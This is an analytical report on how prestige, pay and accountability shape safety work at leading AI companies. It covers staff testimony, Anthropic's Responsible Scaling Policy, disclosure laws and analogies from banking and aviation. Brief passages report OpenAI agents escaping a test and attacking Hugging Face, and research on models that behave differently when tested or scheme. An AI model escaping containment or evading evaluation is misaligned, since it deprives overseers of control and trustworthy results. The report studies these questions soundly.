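Palisade acknowledges that the people it interviewed are not a representative sample. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were most likely to agree. Members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews when the report was published, and only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic.

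Testimony from volunteers can show that some staff hold a view and why they hold it, but not how common the view is. Safety staff will also notice slights to their own team more readily than slights to other teams.

Some safety researchers may care little about prestige. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. People like Nanda might stay in safety work even if their colleagues thought little of it, so the views of those who stayed are weak evidence of how many others low prestige has discouraged.

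In October 2026 *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned after three and a half years at the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported that he had helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, its policy on what dangers to test for and how to respond to them, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

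The essay is mainly about haste and overconfidence. Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was not nearly careful enough for systems that act on their own. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes passages in which he argues that the moment calls for a humility that does not come naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence".

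Robinson's account of recruitment has more to do with prestige. In an extract that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a commentary on the resignation, Robinson writes that as far as he knows he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. OpenAI would probably have hired people with that expertise if it held it in high regard, though recruiters may not have thought of it or may have doubted that it applied to software. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that Robinson's central criticism was substantial and correct, and that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. OpenAI's official response was that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

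Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team explained OpenAI's systems to the outside world, so he saw many launches but may have known less about how research managers judged their own staff. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he told readers he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's speed made this nearly impossible.

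Similar complaints go back at least to 2024. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned that May, he said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team Leike led. Tech Brew, citing an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the team received 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Computing power is probably a better guide to a team's standing than speeches are, because every team wants it and managers have to turn some requests down. Researchers also need it for experiments, so a team that gets little will have fewer results to show at the next review.

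None of the leading AI companies appears to have published its criteria for promotion and performance reviews, which would be the most direct evidence of which work earns prestige. Nor do they appear to have published figures comparing how quickly safety staff and other staff are promoted. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. That could favour a safety researcher with a new method as much as a product engineer, but it would do less for someone whose job is to repeat the same careful checks before every launch.

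### What earlier interviews found

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners from the wider AI industry in India, the United States and parts of East and West Africa. The interviewees worked in fields such as health and conservation, where errors can do serious harm. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which neglected problems in the data caused trouble later on.

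Practitioners knew that good data mattered, but building models brought more recognition than collecting, labelling and checking data. The harm from neglecting this work also tended to appear much later, a delay that Repenning and Sterman also found in manufacturing.

Rakova and colleagues' *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) is based on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations who worked on problems such as bias and fairness. Many had taken on this work in addition to their official roles, and their employers' performance measures often left it out. Companies tended to act after outside pressure, such as bad press. The practitioners hoped the work would one day count towards their own and their teams' goals.

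In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Their results were hard to express in the numbers managers used as targets, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds. In terms of Holmström's model, a reorganisation also removes the manager who had learned how good a worker was, and the new manager has to learn it again.

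All three studies used small, non-random samples, and none focused on the few companies that now build the most advanced systems. The participants mostly worked on data quality, fairness and ethics. An alignment researcher at Anthropic in 2026 may have a very different standing from a fairness specialist at a large software company in 2020.

More recent work has not filled this gap. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They say that formal targets in AI organisations reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers cannot veto a launch. They base these claims on a synthesis of existing research, not a new survey of staff. Andrew Smart of Google also worked on the 2023 interview study, so the two are not fully independent.

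### Safety research that makes careers

Some safety researchers have become famous and powerful. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was the first-named author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper. He also led work on OpenAI's early language models, so his safety research doesn't fully explain his rise. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded a research centre and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

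Younger researchers have done well too. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe careers that moved between leading companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research. Before joining OpenAI, they started an influential position paper on reading AI models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which became part of the title of a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The letter is their own account, written after OpenAI dismissed them in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information, but it shows that safety work had brought them good jobs and influence.

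Many people want careers in safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Admission is now nearly as competitive as at Harvard. Applicants may be worried about AI or attracted by the salaries, but they evidently don't see safety research as a dead end.

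The accounts of success and the complaints can both be accurate because safety covers very different kinds of work. A researcher who discovers that AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested can publish the result, and experts elsewhere can judge it. Other companies can see how good the researcher is, which pressures their current employer to offer more. In Holmström's terms, publication reduces the effect of luck on an employer's estimate of the researcher's ability. A new method also has an obvious author and is useful at more than one company.

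Maintenance has none of these advantages. It includes keeping last year's tests working on this year's models, checking that filters still block dangerous requests, and following up alarms that turn out to be false. Like other prevention, successful maintenance has few visible results, and a rival cannot easily tell who did the work. Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with unusually good safety records value upkeep and don't reward technical novelty disproportionately, and that maintenance often reveals early signs of danger. An AI company that leaves maintenance to whoever has the least bargaining power could therefore miss those signs.

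Documentation is more visible but brings its writers less credit. Thousands of people read the safety report for a major launch, but it appears under the company's name and mostly describes other people's experiments. Robinson oversaw 12 of these reports and became widely known only when he resigned.

The prestige earned by reviewing an incident can depend on how widely known the incident is. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Work on such a famous incident could make someone's career. People can learn the same sort of lesson from a near miss that nobody outside the company hears about, but reviewing it may only embarrass a colleague.

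Companies also influence prestige by deciding what staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. The person said this affected which projects people would take on, because few wanted to spend months on a result they might not be able to publish. Another former researcher said that the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. A study that finds a serious problem may therefore help a researcher's career less than one that finds a solution, even if the company needs both.

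The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* quotes French-Owen as saying that many OpenAI staff worked on threats such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, but that most of this work was not published. Only the company's own managers can give credit for unpublished work, so internal reviews matter more for it than for research that anyone can read.

### Prestige within the safety field

Some people in the field complain that seeking prestige distorts safety research. The forum comment *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* accuses researchers of choosing elaborate projects that impress their peers over "boring grunt work" such as lobbying in Washington. It is one person's opinion and contains no evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because peers can judge a clever paper more easily than a conversation with a senator's assistant.

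Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining the calculations inside it, has attracted many newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated funders. The publication Transformer reports that specialists in language processing complained about newcomers ignoring existing research and rediscovering known methods. Language-model researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for supervisors had drawn some academics into the field. Google DeepMind later scaled back part of its own work in the field.

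A fashionable subject can still be a good one. Researchers may have moved into interpretability because early results were promising, and good scientists should leave a method when it disappoints. Esteem from experts is also one of the better guides for newcomers who can't yet tell which problems matter. It becomes less reliable when the experts share employers, funders and friends. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer describes a community whose members often live together and date each other. If a few senior people there overrate a subject, a junior researcher will have trouble finding someone who disagrees and can offer a job.

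A similar worry applies to research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals of its own while hiding them. In a 2025 paper, researchers compared this work with attempts to teach apes language fifty years earlier, when scientists who hoped for striking results read too much into what the animals did. Prestige could make that mistake more likely, because evidence that an AI system has schemed gets far more attention than evidence that it has not, and an evaluator who gets credit only for discoveries has a reason to exaggerate them.

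### Company shares as a rival incentive

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, including the people who assess whether a new model is safe to release. If these evaluators give a justified warning that delays a valuable model, their own shares may lose value.

Suppose an evaluator owns shares worth $1 million and expects a warning to lower their price by 2 per cent, a loss of $20,000. If the evaluator keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would lower the price by 30 per cent. The average loss from silence is $15,000, so the evaluator has a financial reason to keep quiet. If the chance of an accident were 10 per cent, that average loss would be $30,000, and the evaluator would lose less by giving the warning.

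Owning shares can therefore encourage caution, but only about accidents that would hurt the company. Harm to others lowers the share price only if investors expect the company to pay for it. Respect from colleagues or a better chance of promotion would have to be worth more than $5,000 in the first case, or more than $50,000 with shares worth $10 million, to outweigh the financial reason for silence.

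Some people in the safety field therefore want companies to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. Others object that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it has something to lose by it. Colleagues may also more readily trust an evaluator who shares their gains and losses than one who seems to belong to a separate safety faction. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should act on the evidence in a warning, whatever the evaluator stands to lose, and that its risk management is already failing if the decision depends on how loyal the evaluator looks.

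That reply describes how a company ought to behave, while real managers may well be swayed by loyalty. But a costly warning is useful only if someone gives it, and the cost also deters people from doing so. Cash seems safer for most evaluators, since they can't all be expected to put the public ahead of a large part of their savings.

Some people have been willing to give up their shares in AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. In November 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who had resigned in protest, pledged to donate his shares (Zvi, *AI #195*). These cases show that money does not keep everyone quiet, but they cannot show how many people stayed silent, since those people have no reason to announce it.

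Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would not be very expensive. If each evaluator earned $850,000 a year and received two thirds of it in shares, replacing the shares of 50 evaluators would take about $28 million a year, and the company would keep the shares. Deciding whom to include would be harder. Researchers who move between testing and product work would have to switch pay arrangements each time, which might discourage them from doing testing. Evaluators paid in cash would also still depend on their employer. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her views because the company pays her. That reason would apply equally if she received only a salary.

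The change also would not reach the people who make the final decision. An evaluator can recommend delaying a launch, but executives usually decide, and many of them own far more of the company than the evaluator does.

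## Making named people answerable for safety obligations

One way to give the executives who decide on launches something to lose is to attach their names to the company's safety obligations.

Suppose a company's written policy requires it to test every assistant that reads email, before launch, for the kind of flaw the evaluator found. This duty can put someone's reputation at risk because people can tell whether it was met, which they couldn't do with a promise to "take security seriously". If the policy makes one manager responsible for the test, colleagues know whom to credit or blame. The manager has to record whether the test took place, somebody independent has to read the record, and the result has to reach people whose opinion the manager values, such as directors, colleagues or future employers.

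An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to name one person. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a manager trouble worth 10, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the lapse becomes public and those responsible lose reputation worth 60 in total. A manager who is solely responsible expects to lose 30 by skipping the test, so they run it. If six managers share the duty and the blame equally, each expects to lose only 5, so they would rather skip it.

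How carefully people think also depends on who they must answer to. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological experiments in which people had to justify their judgements. They thought most carefully when they knew beforehand that they would face a well-informed audience whose views they did not know, and which cared more about how they decided than about the outcome. Those who learned of the audience only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already done. If staff first learn of an auditor after a launch, they may therefore mostly defend their decisions.

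### Grading whether a company will comply

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria for judging these policies, each with a grade from A to F. The compliance criterion concerns how likely a company is to keep its commitments, even when staff regard them as "inconvenient chores". It has four indicators:

- Ownership: whether it is clear who is responsible for carrying out the framework.
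- Incentives: whether those people have reasons to comply. Alaga and colleagues suggest both rewards and recognition for complying, and discipline and financial consequences for failing to.
- Monitoring: whether the company checks that people comply, for instance through drills, performance targets and protected channels for whistleblowers.
- Oversight: whether particular people supervise the work, ideally not the same people who do it.

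A separate criterion, empowerment, covers whether the responsible people have enough time, money, information and independence from product teams. Without these, a named person may be blamed for failing at a duty that nobody could have carried out. For instance, making Jan Leike personally answerable for the goals of the OpenAI team he led would not have given the team the computing power that the company had promised it.

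Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. Their rubric is a reasoned checklist illustrated with imaginary frameworks, so it isn't evidence that any of these measures changes behaviour. They suggest applying it through expert surveys, surveys combined with workshops, or audits, but only audits give the graders access to confidential records. Readers of a published framework can judge what a company has promised about compliance, but not whether its staff comply.

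### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 3.0 rewrote the policy in February 2026 and weakened earlier pledges to pause development. The table compares the current text with the four compliance indicators.

| Indicator | What the policy provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
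| Ownership | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy | The officer's name, and an owner for each goal |
| Incentives | Protection for staff who report breaches, and "proportional" corrective action | Recognition for compliance, specific penalties, and any link to pay or promotion |
| Monitoring | Regular internal reviews, an outside review of procedures about once a year, and quarterly updates to the board on reported breaches | A promise to publish the yearly review |
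| Oversight | Board approval of changes to the policy | A clear separation between carrying out the policy and supervising it |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure that safety work has enough resources, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Giving all these duties to one person makes it easy to know whom to hold responsible, but that person may have to judge complaints about decisions they approved. In October 2024, the company announced that one co-founder, Jared Kaplan, would take over the post from another, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder can overrule a product team more easily than a junior compliance officer could, but also has more to lose from a delay.

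Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a risk report that assesses the dangers its models pose and explains why the benefits justify them. The officer and the chief executive approve each report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being as dangerous as Anthropic's, the board and the trust must also approve it. Each report has to describe where the company departed from the safeguards in the previous one and which of its public safety goals it missed.

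At least 200 employees receive the full report. Until July, the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal cuts, because the company said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The two people who approve the report still face scrutiny from the colleagues who read it in full, any of whom can object if the public version hides too much.

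**Public goals.** The policy also requires a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and compared the system's results with those of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Meeting a public deadline can earn a team credit for work that customers never see. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and it set the goal for the company rather than for a named person.

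An earlier review, after the policy's first year, shows the weakness of this arrangement. Anthropic listed four lapses, including tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It named nobody responsible, judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. But a company that can change its own rules can also relax a rule it has broken, so that the same conduct no longer counts as a lapse.

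Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that the company has judged capable of dramatically speeding up AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Under the policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should have "reputational and other incentives" to be candid. They may publish their criticisms, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, if they don't disclose confidential information.

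According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold for speeding up AI research, basing this claim on what it expected from future models. Its safety report for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but described that assessment as uncertain. Because the rule on external review applies to the models in a report, Anthropic could still argue that a report on its current models does not need external review.

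The evaluation group METR had already examined part of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. The timing does not prove that the review caused the announcement, since the company had already warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

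Outsiders could check only some of METR's work. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reviewer that depends on such access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, but METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in this case.

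Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect the person from retaliation. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy, so they can raise a doubt without accusing anyone.

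GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the rewritten policy's roadmap and risk reports as gains in transparency, but notes that they still depend largely on the company reporting on itself. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and points out that Anthropic can change it at any time. If so, the officer's reputation is at risk mainly among people who remember the previous version.

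### Laws that require disclosure

State laws can add legal consequences for breaking such a policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

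The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which these duties apply. That amount would matter little to a large developer. It might care much more about the state's attorney general telling a court, its customers and its recruits that the company had broken its own safety policy.

Other parts of SB 53 rely on informing fewer people. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. An incident can therefore damage a company's reputation with officials without its customers knowing. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic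 risk if they report serious dangers, and large developers have to give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers. The act will require them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53, which requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance but not to name anyone.

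Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises, which the public cannot do from the published framework alone.

### Pledges to the White House

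In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on the safety of advanced AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the signatories as Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor, and an independent committee of directors to receive the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

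The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced some, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

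Six famous people would be embarrassed if their companies missed a deadline the White House had announced. But it is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor and hard to verify that the audit is good, so the deadlines press companies more to sign a contract than to fix what the auditor finds. The accord's four layers provide for reports to directors but not to the public. Anthropic has gone further by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring such evaluators by law.

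Earlier White House pledges suggest what can happen without independent checks. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

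The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no qualifying public evidence, though the company may have had good security that it chose not to describe. Outsiders could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing, so neither could gain or lose much reputation by its conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way others can verify. They did not test whether naming a responsible executive would have raised the scores.

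### Personal accountability in British banking

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the failures of the financial crisis by blaming collective decisions. Regulators have to approve each senior manager. The bank gives regulators a written statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how all the managers' duties fit together. Regulators can take action against a manager if something goes wrong in that manager's area, but they have to show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

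The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, reported in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) that around 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The regime's effects are also hard to isolate because it began for all banks at once, alongside other reforms to pay and bank structure. The survey is better evidence that managers know their responsibilities than that banks have become safer.

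Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague. Staley remained in charge until 2021, so a public penalty need not end a career. The case is also a warning for AI companies, whose anonymous reporting channels depend on senior people not trying to identify those who use them.

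In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. An AI executive who accepted a team's assurance that a model was safe, without asking what the team had tested, would be in a similar position.

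AI companies could copy the statements of responsibilities without waiting for a law. They would find it harder to copy the regulator, which can demand documents, interview staff and keep an unsuitable person out of the job. Bankers also work under rules that have developed over decades, whereas experts still disagree about what counts as reasonable steps to test an advanced AI model. That uncertainty encourages managers to collect paperwork in case somebody questions them later. Banks have also complained that the regime is an administrative burden, and in July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to simplify it.

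### Blame, concealment and aviation

The most serious objection to naming people is that they will hide their mistakes. The engineers Repenning and Sterman studied hid design problems because they feared their managers, and they would probably have hidden more if the company had published their names.

Suppose that a manager discovers that the team forgot to run a required test. Admitting it costs the manager *B* in blame. Hiding it costs nothing unless somebody finds out, which has a probability of *q*, and then costs *B* plus an additional *H* for the deception. The manager does better by admitting the mistake only if

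*B* < *q*(*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 30, *H* is 60 and *q* is one quarter, the manager expects to lose 22.5 by hiding the mistake and 30 by reporting it, and so hides it. If the company halves the blame for an honest mistake to 15, the expected loss from hiding it is 18.75, and the manager reports it. But the manager now expects to lose only 15 from a forgotten test instead of 22.5, and so has less reason to prevent one. Better monitoring avoids this trade-off. With *B* still at 30, the manager would report the mistake if the chance of discovery were above one third.

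Aviation has dealt with the problem by forgiving many honest mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar error on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

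The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

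In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, kept the reports confidential and protected people from punishment for most of what they reported. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the law and more than 900 in the first year under it, according to Nørbjerg (2003) in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. The increase is far too large to be chance, but the law changed several things at once, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

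Forgiving honest mistakes is compatible with naming the people in charge. Under Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, an airline has to identify an accountable executive, who answers for its whole safety management system. The executive must make sure that reports come in and that somebody acts on them, while a pilot who misreads a chart can admit it without losing a licence.

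An AI company could divide responsibility in the same way. An engineer who accidentally switched off the monitoring of a model could report it without punishment, but an executive who launched a model knowing it had failed a required test would not be protected. Anthropic's policy protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches, but does not promise leniency to those who report their own mistakes.

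Removing names from reports would also protect staff less than it does in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone at an AI company who reads about a fault in a model's filters may know the few people who maintain them. An outside body that combined reports from several companies would make staff harder to identify, but the companies would have to trust it with details they now keep from their rivals.

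## Pressure from staff, customers and rivals

An executive responsible for a company's safety obligations still works for that company and usually wants it to succeed. Staff and customers can put pressure on the company as a whole because it depends on their skills and money. Both can leave, and a rival with a better reputation can attract them.

### Staff who object or leave

Employees see more of a company's safety work than any outsider does. They may know that a model failed a test, or that managers cut a review short, long before the public does. The best are also hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for leading researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

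In autumn 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also became friendlier to regulation, backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees say they helped bring about this change.

OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate but ultimately based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Curi's sources added that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to scrutiny of recent safety incidents. Companies had come to expect some regulation and wanted to shape it. All these pressures grew at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the staff contributed. The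 case for their influence is strongest for the donation, because researchers had objected to that particular group, but giving up a donation is a much smaller concession for a company than delaying a model.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed, and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

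Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That made it harder to dismiss his warning as a marketing stunt, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps. His warning was therefore mainly a prediction about incentives, and it gave regulators no specific lapse to investigate.

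When safety staff resign, a more careful rival may gain by hiring them. Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August, all within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Departures on that scale damage a company's reputation, but they also leave fewer people inside to object to later decisions.

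Employees with enough power to stop a reckless launch can also use it to defeat the directors who supervise the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because directors believed he had misled them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign. Altman got his job back. Several people who later left over safety, including Leike, appear not to have signed the letter.

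Staff can only object to plans they know about. In autumn 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a particular court in Washington that the danger was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override much state legislation on AI safety. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised Anthropic for promoting the bill in a way that made it hard for people inside or outside the company to object. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin still thought states would lose the power to stop a dangerous model, and urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure.

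### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. They and the company disagree about why.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the escaped agents. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute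 over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

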